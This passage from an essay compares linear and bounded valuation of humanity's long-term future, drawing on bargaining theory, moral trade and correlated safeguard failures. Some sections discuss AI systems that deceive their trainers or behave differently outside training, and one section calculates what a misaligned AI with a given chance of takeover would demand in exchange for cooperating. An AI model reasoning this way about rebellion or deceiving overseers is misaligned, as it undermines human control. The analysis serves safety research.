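Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.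 At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Human experts also share errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025, so two quite different groups made the same mistake. Averaging still helped overall, because the median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's. But accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk, so the tournament results don't easily show whose view of a drastic plan to trust.

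### Safeguards that fail together

A plan is more likely to fail if its safeguards share a flaw, whereas correlated errors among analysts only affect how much evidence their agreement provides. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in 10 billion. If they always coincide, it is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

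Partial overlap between failures is nearly as bad as complete overlap. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats all ten safeguards at once, such as an AI system that has learned to deceive its trainers. Suppose also that each safeguard sometimes fails independently, which brings its total failure rate to 10%. The chance of disaster is then about 5%, or 500 million times what it would be if all the failures were independent. A developer who tested each safeguard separately would see a 10% failure rate whether or not the failures were linked.

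Dung and Mai consider seven methods of making AI systems safe and seven conditions that might cause those methods to fail. Three of the cheapest methods are training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including early deception and extreme or abrupt growth in ability. Very high ability defeats human ratings because people can no longer judge the answers, while sudden jumps are the main threat to the other two. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system behaves well in training but differently elsewhere. The comparison rests on judgement rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that a plan combining the cheapest methods has fewer independent layers of protection than the number of methods implies.

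The effect of correlation reverses when every part of a plan must succeed. A plan with five such steps, each 93% likely to succeed, has a 70% chance of success if the steps are independent and a 93% chance if they succeed or fail together. To tell whether a shared assumption counts against a plan, a linear valuer therefore has to know whether its parts are backups for one another or must all succeed.

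The same question arises if governments apply one plan everywhere. Suppose ten regions each hold a tenth of the possible value of the future, and any plan works with probability 0.7. The regions can all use the same plan, which works everywhere or nowhere, or each can use a different plan that fails independently of the others.

| What a failure does | Expected value, one plan everywhere | Expected value, ten different plans |
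|---|---|---|
| Ruins one region, and nobody learns from it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ruins one region, but others help it recover half its value | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Ruins every region | 0.70 | 0.03 |

If failures stay local and nobody learns from them, using one plan everywhere only raises the variance. All ten regions fail together 30% of the time, compared with about six times in a million for ten different plans, but the mean is 0.70 either way, so someone who values outcomes linearly has no reason to avoid the single plan. If successful regions can teach the others, the single plan also has a lower mean, because when it fails, no region has a working plan to share. Regions might be able to learn from each other in this way about political constitutions or policies on the rights of AI systems.

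A superintelligent AI that escaped control probably would not stay in one region, so ten independent attempts to build superintelligent AI would be ten chances of ruining everyone. The chance of none going wrong would be only about 3%. For this danger, a single plan is better than diversity, and it would be better still for nobody to try until the chance of failure is much lower.

### When correlation raises the value of the future

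The chain of steps leads to a strong argument against spreading decisions among many people. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as how society treats digital minds, how it divides up space and whether it understands wellbeing correctly. One very low score would then make the total value low, even if every other score were high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

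In the simple model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. But suppose all five scores are the same number, U, perhaps because one person makes every decision and is equally wise about all of them. The average score on each factor is still 1/2, but the expected product is now the expected value of U⁵, which is 1/6, as Forethought points out in *How to Make the Future Better*.

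The expected product of two factors is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how much they move together. This is 1/4 if the factors are independent and 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 if they are identical. When the factors move together, high scores multiply other high scores, and low scores do less damage because they mostly multiply other low scores.

| Five factors | Independent | Identical |
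|---|---|---|
| Average score on each factor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected value of the future | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| Median value | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Chance that the value exceeds 0.5 | 0.08% | 13% |

A linear valuer has to take this argument seriously because correlation here raises the mean more than fivefold. Even a single decision-maker who averaged only 0.36 on each factor would do as well in expectation as many independent ones who averaged 0.50. Forethought finds the argument intriguing but admits that it conflicts with the same essay's general preference for spreading power.

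The argument works only if value is a product of the factors, a single decision-maker's scores on them are nearly identical, and the scores under shared power are nearly independent. The last two conditions are doubtful. Someone who is wise about the welfare of AI systems may have poor judgement about space law. People who share power read the same evidence and can correct one another, so they do not decide at random. If good institutions raised the average score on each factor from 0.50 to 0.70, independent decisions would have an expected value of 0.168, slightly more than the single decision-maker's 1/6.

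### Uncertainty about the size of the prize

Uncertainty can also make the best futures look more valuable. If the best uses of resources are worth vastly more than ordinary ones, the distribution of value across uses has a fat tail. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that someone who only suspects this should still expect a fat tail. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of a galaxy is worth 10 times as much as an ordinary good use, and a 10% chance that it is worth a million times as much. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the less likely possibility.

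Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, finds a similar pattern when he compares trying to improve the distant future with trying to do good soon. When he allows for uncertainty about the numbers in his models, the expected-value case for the distant future gets stronger, but it also relies more on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. So doubt about a model is not always a reason for caution. A linear valuer who objects to a drastic bet only because it depends on unlikely, extreme outcomes is no longer maximising expected value.

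However, the ratio of 100,000 depends on using the value of the ordinary use as the fixed unit. If the value of the best use is fixed at 1 instead, the ordinary use is worth 0.1 with probability 90% and one millionth with probability 10%, which averages 0.09. The best use then looks only about 11 times as good. If the uncertainty is about facts, such as how much happiness a given amount of energy can support, both uses can be measured in happiness, and the larger ratio may be right. If the uncertainty is about which moral view is correct, there may be no common unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the choice of scale can then change which strategy comes out ahead.

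Even if the best feasible future is that valuable, both strategies could lead to it. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of reaching it at once and a further 0.9q chance later. Doubling the value of that future doubles the value of these chances, just as it does for the bet. The bet gains relative to safety only if dystopia does not become proportionally worse, but it might, because suffering may also have a fat tail. A fat tail in value also makes the best future a narrower target, which lowers both P and q.

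A large prize does not by itself favour giving everything to one person. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of knowing the best use of resources, and every other use is nearly worthless. Giving all the resources to one of them yields a 10% chance of the whole prize, while dividing them equally yields a tenth of the prize on average. Someone who values outcomes linearly is indifferent between these options, unless the person who was right could persuade the others, in which case dividing the resources is better.

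### Choosing the decision-maker

The case for a single decision-maker therefore depends mainly on whether the factors multiply and whether anyone could choose the right person. Every part of the future would rest on the assumption that this choice was right. Suppose a ruler who is as good as they seem would score 0.9 on each of the five factors, for a value of 0.59, and one who isn't would score 0.3, for a value of almost zero. Many independent decision-makers achieve 1/32, so backing the ruler is better if the chance of having chosen well is above about 5%. In a model where the worst outcome is zero, even severe doubt about the ruler's character is not enough to reject the plan.

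The result changes if bad rulers can do worse than waste the future. Suppose a bad ruler has an even chance of creating a dystopia worth −1. Backing a ruler then requires about a 49% chance of having chosen well, or about 61% if the alternative is a set of good institutions worth 0.168.

Forethought gives three reasons to doubt that anyone could reach that level of confidence, especially about themselves. People with great power may give in to temptation or lose touch with reality among flatterers. Their goals may change once they have power. They may also be wrong about their own motives, because sincerely believing that they would rule well helps people gain power, whether or not the belief is true. These faults would tend to lower every factor together. Supporters of a candidate usually rely on the same public record, so their agreement adds little evidence, and the candidate who looks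 best is probably overrated. Forethought cites the terrible record of centralised power as a reason to handle the argument with care.

Even a fairly decent dictator might use the cosmos badly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as worlds that everyone considers good. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with copies. If they all agreed to create the shared good instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, making them a thousand times better off. A dictator with the same values has nobody to make this agreement with and would create only copies. The result depends on people sharing some values and on a way to enforce the agreement, such as taxation. It also fails for some kinds of preference.

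Society could gain much of the benefit of correlation without choosing a ruler. Better public reasoning, or honest AI advisers that everyone could consult, might improve decisions about digital minds, space and wellbeing at the same time. But if everyone consulted the same adviser, a mistake in its training could spoil all of those decisions, so people would still need some advisers built on different assumptions.

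## What can a linear-value agent gain by cooperating instead of gambling?

A government or company that took the drastic bet would probably have rivals trying to bring about a different future first. The bet would then be partly a contest, and rivals can often make an agreement instead of competing. Many people would settle because they dislike uncertainty. A linear valuer needs a different reason, and the main one is familiar to political scientists from the study of war.

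### The bargaining range

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so both could do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows this with a simple model. Two sides, A and B, want to divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and each side loses an amount c to the fighting. On average, A gets p − c from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c.

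Suppose that an agreement would give A a share x and B the rest. A prefers this to fighting if x is above p − c, and B prefers it if 1 − x is above 1 − p − c. Both therefore prefer the agreement if

p − c < x < p + c.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so even if neither dislikes risk, both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

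The model assumes that there is one true probability of winning, that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average size, and that the sides can divide the prize. A linear valuer barely meets the second condition, because they are indifferent between the gamble and the share. The third is easier to meet because 20 billion galaxies are easier to divide than a throne, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia went to war over in 1870. Even if the prize can't be divided, the sides can agree to draw lots for it, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. A linear valuer who wants a gamble can therefore have one without a fight that might ruin the prize.

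How much the two sides gain from an agreement depends on c, and most of the usual losses from war are tiny on a cosmic scale. A linear valuer would lose almost nothing from a war that set civilisation back by a century but did no lasting damage. They could lose far more from a race to build superintelligent AI, because it might end in extinction. Suppose two evenly matched rivals are racing, the race has a 20% chance of destroying everything, and an agreement would remove this danger. Each rival has a 40% chance of winning the cosmos, instead of 50%, so c is 0.1 for each. Both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

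### When the other side dislikes risk

A linear valuer can do better still if the other side's valuation is concave. Suppose the other side values a share of the cosmos at the square root of its size. An even chance of everything is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to them, and so is a guaranteed quarter, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. They would accept any share above 25%, even if fighting used up no resources. The linear valuer can therefore get up to 75% by agreement, compared with an average of 50% by fighting.

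More generally, if the linear valuer would win with probability p, the concave side would settle for (1 − p)²:

| Linear valuer's chance of winning | Least the concave side would accept | Most the linear valuer could get | Gain over a costless contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 19% | 9 points |
| 25% | 56% | 44% | 19 points |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 25 points |
| 80% | 4% | 96% | 16 points |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 point |

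In the row for 80%, a linear valuer whose rival has a square-root valuation can make peace by giving up slightly more than 4% of the pie, rather than 20%. This gives them a reason to share, which they lacked when the choice was between 80% of the pie and an 80% chance of all of it.

The figures in the table are upper limits, and the actual split depends on how the two sides bargain. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For an even contest, it gives the linear valuer about 63% and the concave side about 37%. The linear valuer gets more because they are less averse to the risk of a contest.

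This advantage may not last. Forethought points out that many people could get most of what they want from a bargain made today, because they mostly want goods with steeply diminishing returns. Once they are very rich, any remaining wishes may be linear and much harder to satisfy, such as a wish to own ever more galaxies. A linear valuer therefore has a reason to bargain early, although a permanent bargain made before anyone understands what is at stake could lock in a mistake.

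### Moral trade

In the examples so far, both sides want the same resources. Two sides can gain even more if they want different things. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both believe the world is better for it.

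Such trades are possible even between people who oppose each other on an issue. In another of Ord's examples, one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

The most important trade for a linear valuer might be over galaxies. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. Forethought imagines an agreement in which the majority turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the utilitarians use all the other galaxies they can reach. The utilitarians give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion, so both groups get almost everything they want. In a fight, each group would risk losing nearly all of this to win the small part that the other group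 values most.

Other differences would also make trade possible. Some people may care especially about our solar system or planets where humans could live, while others don't mind where their resources are. Some may want benefits soon, while others are willing to wait. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, and a concave valuer would gladly let a linear valuer take on that risk at its expected value.

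In the running example, agreements like this could make the safety-focused strategy much more valuable. Suppose that a common-sense utopia has a 70% chance of reaching such an agreement, and that the agreement would give the linear valuer's side 90% of the galaxies, put to their best use. This is equivalent to a q of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The safety-focused option is then worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.63, or about 0.62, slightly more than the bet's 0.6. The majority would not have to adopt linear values, as long as they had little use for most of the galaxies.

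The main difficulty is that other people may want those galaxies too. Two groups with linear values and different targets can still gain by not fighting, but they have little else to offer each other. Suppose each controls half of all resources. If each pursues its own aim, it achieves half of what it could with everything. They might do better with a hybrid good that both value, such as a society of beings who are both very happy and very wise. But pooling their resources to create it helps both groups only if each values the hybrid more than half as much as what it thinks is the best use of the same resources. If both groups have very specific ideas about the best use of matter, they would probably value any compromise much less than half as much.

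Groups that seem similar may have the least to trade. Two people who care most about worship but believe in different gods can't easily share a temple. Forethought suggests that either would gain more from a deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

Altruists may also be a small minority among people with linear preferences. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, about one in 100 people with approximately linear preferences would be. Others might want to fill galaxies with copies of themselves or shrines in their own honour. If all these people divided the distant galaxies equally, the altruists would get 1%. In the running example, cutting the linear valuer's share from 90% to 1% lowers the value of the safety-focused option from 0.62 to less than 0.06. An agreement with a majority whose preferences are concave is therefore worth a great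 deal only if there are few other claimants or most of them have similar aims.

### Seeking power first

A stronger party usually gets a better deal, so a linear valuer might try to gain power before bargaining. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that people should usually try to increase the total available to everyone instead of their own share of it.

His practical argument is that other people resist attempts to gather power. An attempt made for good purposes looks much like a selfish one, and others have good reason to oppose both. MacAskill considers someone so pessimistic about human judgement that they would rather hand control to a superintelligent AI that may or may not have good values. He thinks this person would fail, because others would consider the plan too risky and take away their power. In the running example, if opponents had a 30% chance of stopping the bet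 and leaving the bettor with nothing, the bet's value would fall from 0.6 to 0.42.

MacAskill also appeals to a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing whose position they will occupy. Suppose that ten equally powerful groups want different futures, and that a struggle between them would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would expect 8% of the total from a struggle and 10% from sharing equally, so they would choose to share.

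A linear valuer who knows that their group is the strongest could reasonably ask why they should ignore that fact. One answer is that the other groups may be reasoning in much the same way, in which case one group's decision to seize power is evidence that others will try it too. Another is that nobody knows what they would value after long reflection, so everyone is behind a veil of ignorance to some extent. Neither answer would persuade someone who was sure of both their values and their strength.

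MacAskill also argues that people can't be sure how they would behave once they had power. The doubts about a ruler's character raised in the case for a single decision-maker apply here too, even to a ruler who is honest about their present aims. If power had a 50% chance of changing someone's goals, a 70% chance of control would give them only a 35% chance of the future they now want.

He doesn't think these arguments are decisive. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes spent decades building influence, and cooperative people can be too trusting of bad actors. He recommends ways of gaining influence that work better for people who are right, such as public argument.

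The case against seeking power also depends on a comparison with a world where people's values would converge. If values never converge, a hundredfold gain in an ordinary person's power is worth about a millionth of the possible value. That gain is easy to match in a world where values would converge. Forethought supposes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future that is 10% as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, or the quality of surviving futures by little more than one in a million, would then do as much good as the gain in power.

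The comparison can differ for those who are already powerful. Suppose a government could gain 30% of the possible value by seizing control if values don't converge, and 5% by cooperating if they do. Ignoring other effects, cooperation has the higher expected value only if the government thinks convergence is at least 86% likely. Few people could be that confident. A powerful linear valuer therefore needs to see what they would gain from an agreement even if nobody ever comes to share their values.

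The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, shows how a gamble can hurt other people with the same aims. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried completely agreed that donors should be close to risk-neutral. He put the chance that he would end up able to give away less than $1 billion at under 10%. At the time, he was the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and 80,000 Hours reports that all the staff of his Future Fund resigned. Wiblin, the interviewer, later wrote that risk neutrality about money was "severely misguided", partly because a failed gamble can do more harm than doing nothing. The collapse is an imperfect test of risk neutrality, since a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. But a linear valuer who cares about the total good has to count the losses a failed gamble would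 cause for everyone working towards it, as well as the gambler's own.

### How agreements fail

If a bargaining range always exists when both sides lose something by fighting, rational governments should never go to war. Fearon gives two main reasons they sometimes do. They may have private information and an incentive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

The sides may disagree about who would win, for example. If both people in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. In general, no split can satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + 2c. If two companies each think they have a 70% chance of winning an AI race, their estimates add up to 1.4, and there is no agreement that both prefer unless c is above 0.2. Such shared optimism is quite likely, because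 plans chosen for looking best tend to be overrated. The two companies could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strengths and hide its weaknesses.

A side can also lie about its attitude to risk. A concave valuer gets a better deal by pretending to be linear, because a linear valuer demands more. Suppose a linear valuer makes one final offer to a rival in the AI race described earlier, which has a 20% chance of destroying everything. A linear rival would refuse anything below 40%, while a rival with a square-root valuation would accept 16%. If the linear valuer offers 40%, they keep 60% for certain. If they offer 16%, they keep 84% when the rival is concave, but a linear rival refuses and the race gives them 40% on average.

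If there is a 60% chance that the rival's values are concave, the lower offer is worth 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.66, which is more than the 0.6 from the higher offer. But it also carries a 40% chance of a race, and so an 8% chance of destroying everything. A linear valuer who bargains carefully could therefore still run a considerable risk of catastrophe to get better terms. Reliable information about what each side wants would remove the reason to take that risk.

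Even when both sides know all the facts, they may be unable to trust each other. Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as a common feature of the commitment problems that lead to war. Suppose one of two rivals is about to gain a big advantage in AI. If the declining side races now, it has a 40% chance of winning everything. If it waits, its chance of beating the other side falls from 50% to 20%. The stronger side can then expect 64% from a race and won't accept less in a deal, which leaves at most 36% for the declining side. The declining side therefore does better by racing now.

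The stronger side could promise to be generous later, but it may have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon notes that a rising power could also make concessions in advance. That is difficult here because nearly everything a linear valuer wants is in the distant future, and nobody can hand it over today. A smaller shift in power would not prevent an agreement, since in this example the declining side races only if its later chance of winning would be below 25%.

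Countries can reduce the problem by keeping some power of their own. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, which would give them considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could increase it by building more data centres and chip factories. Superintelligent AI might later make it possible to enforce contracts with near certainty, but the parties would first have to get through the dangerous period.

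Moral trade has further problems of trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, and Ord adds that she can't know whether he would have become a vegetarian without the deal. The parties can solve the first problem with inspections, or by depositing money they lose if they cheat. The second is harder, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. The same problem would arise if a majority sold the utilitarians its claims to galaxies it might never have used anyway.

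A linear valuer may find it especially hard to be trusted. Ord observes that under most consequentialist theories, people should break an unenforced deal if doing so leads to a better outcome and wouldn't damage anyone's reputation. Other people know this and will ask for stronger guarantees. A linear valuer who treats promises as binding is therefore a more attractive partner. This commitment can be worthwhile even by linear standards. For example, a deal that promises 60% of the cosmos is better than a 40% chance of all of it only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word.

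### Threats

People can also use bargaining to make others worse off. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he would probably prefer that she didn't exist. Ord notes a milder version in moral trade, where someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

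Carried-out threats could destroy much of the value of the future even if they used few resources. Forethought considers a case where they use 1% of all resources. If bads count as heavily as goods, the value of an otherwise perfect future falls from 1 to 0.98. If bads count ten times as heavily, it falls to 0.89, and if they count 100 times as heavily, it falls to slightly below 0. Threats that nobody carries out can also do damage, because people who give in to them lose resources they would have used well.

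Linear valuers may be especially attractive targets for blackmail. If someone thinks that a thousand times as much suffering is a thousand times as bad, a blackmailer can always increase the pressure by threatening more of it. If their valuation has a floor, threats of anything worse than that floor add no pressure. Laws already forbid threats of violence, but Forethought doubts that anyone could draw an objective line that excluded every threat to destroy something another person values.

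One advantage of the drastic bet is that someone who won control of everything would have no human rivals left to threaten them. Suppose a sharing agreement gives a linear valuer 80% of the cosmos, but other groups would use 1% of it for threats. If bads count ten times as heavily as goods, the agreement is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, still more than the bet's 0.6. It would be worth less than the bet if the other groups used more than 2% for threats. A linear valuer should therefore be willing to give up a fair amount for an agreement that reliably prevents threats.

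### The price of a deal with a risk-neutral AI

The same calculations show how much an AI that values resources linearly could demand in return for cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) imagines a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It is risk-neutral and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, it would cooperate only if humans offered it more than half the universe.

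Such an offer would waste an enormous amount of value and might give the AI the means to take the rest. The offer would also be hard to believe. If the AI thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would keep their promise, they would have to offer it more than 98% of the universe. Below 50%, no offer would be large enough. The AI would want a large reward even for small favours. If a task lowered its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, it would want almost 2% of the universe in return.

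A risk-averse AI would cooperate for far less money. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers one that values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. With the same 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of being paid, it would cooperate for about $394, or about 10 cents a day if spread over time as a wage. Forethought therefore suggests that developers try to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, as a safeguard in case the AIs end up with the wrong goals.

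The offer works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. An AI almost certain of winning would rebel whether or not it was risk-averse. Weaker AIs might still reveal that they were misaligned, or help with safety research, before anyone built one that powerful.

A powerful group of people with linear values would be in much the same position as the paperclip-maker. If it had an even chance of taking over and would lose nothing it cared about by failing, others would have to offer it more than half of everything, and they might prefer to use their resources to stop it. The group could avoid that conflict if trying to take over would put its own goals at serious risk, because it would then accept a smaller share. In the earlier race, where the chance of ruin was 20%, it would accept a little over 40%. If its rivals could also reduce its chance of winning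 to 25%, it would accept slightly more than 20%.

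## How much of the gap with concave views do these reasons close?

In the running example, a linear valuer's reasons for caution mostly affect two probabilities. Good institutions and moral trade raise q, the chance that a common-sense utopia later develops into the best feasible future. Shrinkage and doubts about the underlying model lower P, the bet's chance of reaching that future.

Someone with the bounded valuation in the example preferred the safety-focused option before making any of these corrections. The corrections can lead a linear valuer to choose it too, though the two people still value the outcomes differently.

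### The break-even lines

Suppose the bet's chance of dystopia stays at 10%, so P can't exceed 0.90, and any decrease in P raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The bet is then worth P − 0.1 on both views.

On linear value, the safety-focused option is still worth about 0.05 + 0.9q. On bounded value, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 if it stays modest and 1 if it grows into the best feasible future, which averages 0.8 + 0.2q. The safety-focused option is therefore worth 0.05 + 0.9(0.8 + 0.2q), or 0.77 + 0.18q. Each person prefers safety when

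linear: P < 0.15 + 0.9q

bounded: P < 0.87 + 0.18q.

| q | Linear valuer prefers safety if P is below | Bounded valuer prefers safety if P is below | Distance between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.92 (always) | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.98 (always) | 0.29 |

If q is above one sixth, the bounded valuer's threshold for taking the bet is higher than P can be, so they choose safety however good the bet looks. The linear valuer does the same only if q is above 0.83.

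The distance between the lines is 0.72(1 − q). The two people disagree only about the value of a utopia that stays modest, which is worth 0.8 to one of them and almost nothing to the other. The safety-focused option leads to that outcome with probability 0.9(1 − q), and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Raising q makes that outcome less likely, which narrows the gap between the two views.

Lowering P doesn't do this. If P falls from 0.70 to 0.35, the bet's value drops by 0.35 on both views. With q at 0.25, the bet is then worth 0.25 on both views, while safety is worth 0.275 to the linear valuer and 0.815 to the bounded valuer. Both now choose safety, but the linear valuer prefers it only slightly and would return to the bet if news raised P to 0.40.

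Both people can come to choose safety without q rising to 0.61 or P falling to 0.15, the separate thresholds. Because the line is straight, half of each change is enough, giving a q of about 0.31 and a P of about 0.43. The illustrative guesses used earlier, a q of 0.25 and a P of 0.44, come close, but the bet still has slightly more linear value, 0.34 compared with 0.28 for safety.

The distance can also shrink if the bet's failures are usually mild. Suppose that the 0.35 lost from P goes to a permanent common-sense utopia instead of extinction. The bet is still worth 0.25 to the linear valuer but now 0.53 to the bounded valuer, who minds this kind of failure much less. With q at 0.25, the distance between the lines falls from 0.54 to 0.26, because both strategies now have a fair chance of producing the outcome the two people disagree about.

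### Where the two still disagree

The linear valuer will want to act if the chance of a near-best future is about to disappear. Suppose a few powers will soon divide up the cosmos for good, which lowers the probability that the choice stays open from 0.7 to 0.1. With the other three conditions unchanged, q falls to about 0.04. The linear valuer would then take any bet with a P above 0.18, while the bounded valuer would still need a P of about 0.88. An agreement to postpone the division would remove much of this disagreement. Someone who already wants to act should also be suspicious of their belief that time is running out, because it too is an estimate and may rest on the same faulty model as the plan.

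Better evidence can widen the practical disagreement between linear and bounded valuers. If P is 0.70 and the evidence is strong enough that the estimate needs no shrinkage, then when q is 0.25 the linear valuer prefers the bet by 0.6 to 0.28, while the bounded valuer prefers safety by 0.82 to 0.6. This case is unlikely to arise soon, because nobody can test handing over a whole civilisation before doing it. A much later society might be able to test a plan in a few distant galaxies before staking the rest on it. Its linear valuers would have no reason to distrust a good result if success in those galaxies was reliable evidence about the others.

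Some forms of caution rule out a better future. If a treaty permanently confined humanity to the solar system, q would be zero, and a linear valuer would prefer to the treaty a bet with a 20% chance of the best feasible future, a 10% chance of dystopia and a 70% chance of extinction. By the bounded valuer's measure, humanity would lose at most a fifth of what it could achieve by accepting the treaty.

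The two people also disagree about preventing extinction in a society that will certainly stay modest. Reducing its risk of extinction from 10% to zero is worth 0.08 in bounded value and 0.00001 in linear value. The linear valuer would give up that protection for any chance above 1 in 100,000 of the best feasible future. None of the arguments for caution alters this trade, because nearly all of the linear valuer's reason to protect a modest society is that it may become something much greater.

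But the two people agree on the value of making the bet safer. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to the best feasible future adds 0.1 to the bet's value on both views, and so does moving the same amount from dystopia to extinction. So a linear valuer and a bounded valuer who disagree about whether to launch a superintelligent AI can still agree on how much a given safety improvement is worth, as long as somebody is going to launch it.

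### Concave views that favour the bet

The example's bounded valuation is an unusually cautious kind of concave view. Suppose a common-sense utopia uses 0.0001 of the resources of the best feasible future, as its linear value implies. On a square-root valuation, it is worth 0.01 as much as that future. With q at zero, a square-root valuer would prefer safety only if P were below 0.16, which is almost the linear valuer's threshold. At the original P of 0.70, the square-root valuer would take the bet.

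With the original numbers, someone prefers safety only if they value a permanent common-sense utopia at more than 0.61. A bounded valuation can do this only if its ceiling is very low. The table uses the same shape of curve as before, units ÷ (units + k), but k is now the share of all attainable resources at which value reaches half its ceiling. The table sets q to zero and rescales values so that the best feasible future is worth 1.

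| k | Value of a common-sense utopia | Prefers safety if P is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.000025 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The value of 0.8 in the running example therefore requires a curve that is already halfway to its ceiling when humanity has used 1/40,000 of what it could. Someone may well believe this, because a free and flourishing society around one star seems most of the way to the best anyone could hope for. But to justify 0.8, they need this specific belief as well as the general idea that returns diminish.

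The ceiling also has to apply to the value humanity adds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more natural to put a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole, but that view is almost linear over the range humanity can affect. This is because, on leading theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of a much larger one, which may be infinite and probably contains many other civilisations.

For example, suppose that other civilisations have already produced 1,000 units of value, that humanity can add at most one, and that a total of n units is worth n ÷ (n + 1,000). Adding half a unit then achieves 50.01% of the gain from adding a whole unit. A common-sense utopia that adds 0.0001 of a unit achieves about 0.0001 of the possible gain, as it would if value were linear. Someone with this bounded view would have the same break-even line as someone who values outcomes linearly, and would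 need the same reasons to be cautious.

Limiting the value of humanity's own contribution avoids this result but can lead to odd preferences. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and a contribution of x units from humanity is worth x ÷ (x + 10).

- Option A adds 5 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15.
- Option B adds 15 units if the aliens have produced nothing and none if they have produced 10, so the universe ends up with 15 or 10.

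Option B is better for the universe because both options have an even chance of yielding 15 units, but B otherwise yields 10 and A only 5. However, the average value of humanity's contribution is 0.33 with A and 0.30 with B, so this view prefers A. That preference violates stochastic dominance. Concave valuers who want to avoid this violation have a reason to adopt the universe-wide view, which would bring their attitude to the bet close to the linear valuer's.

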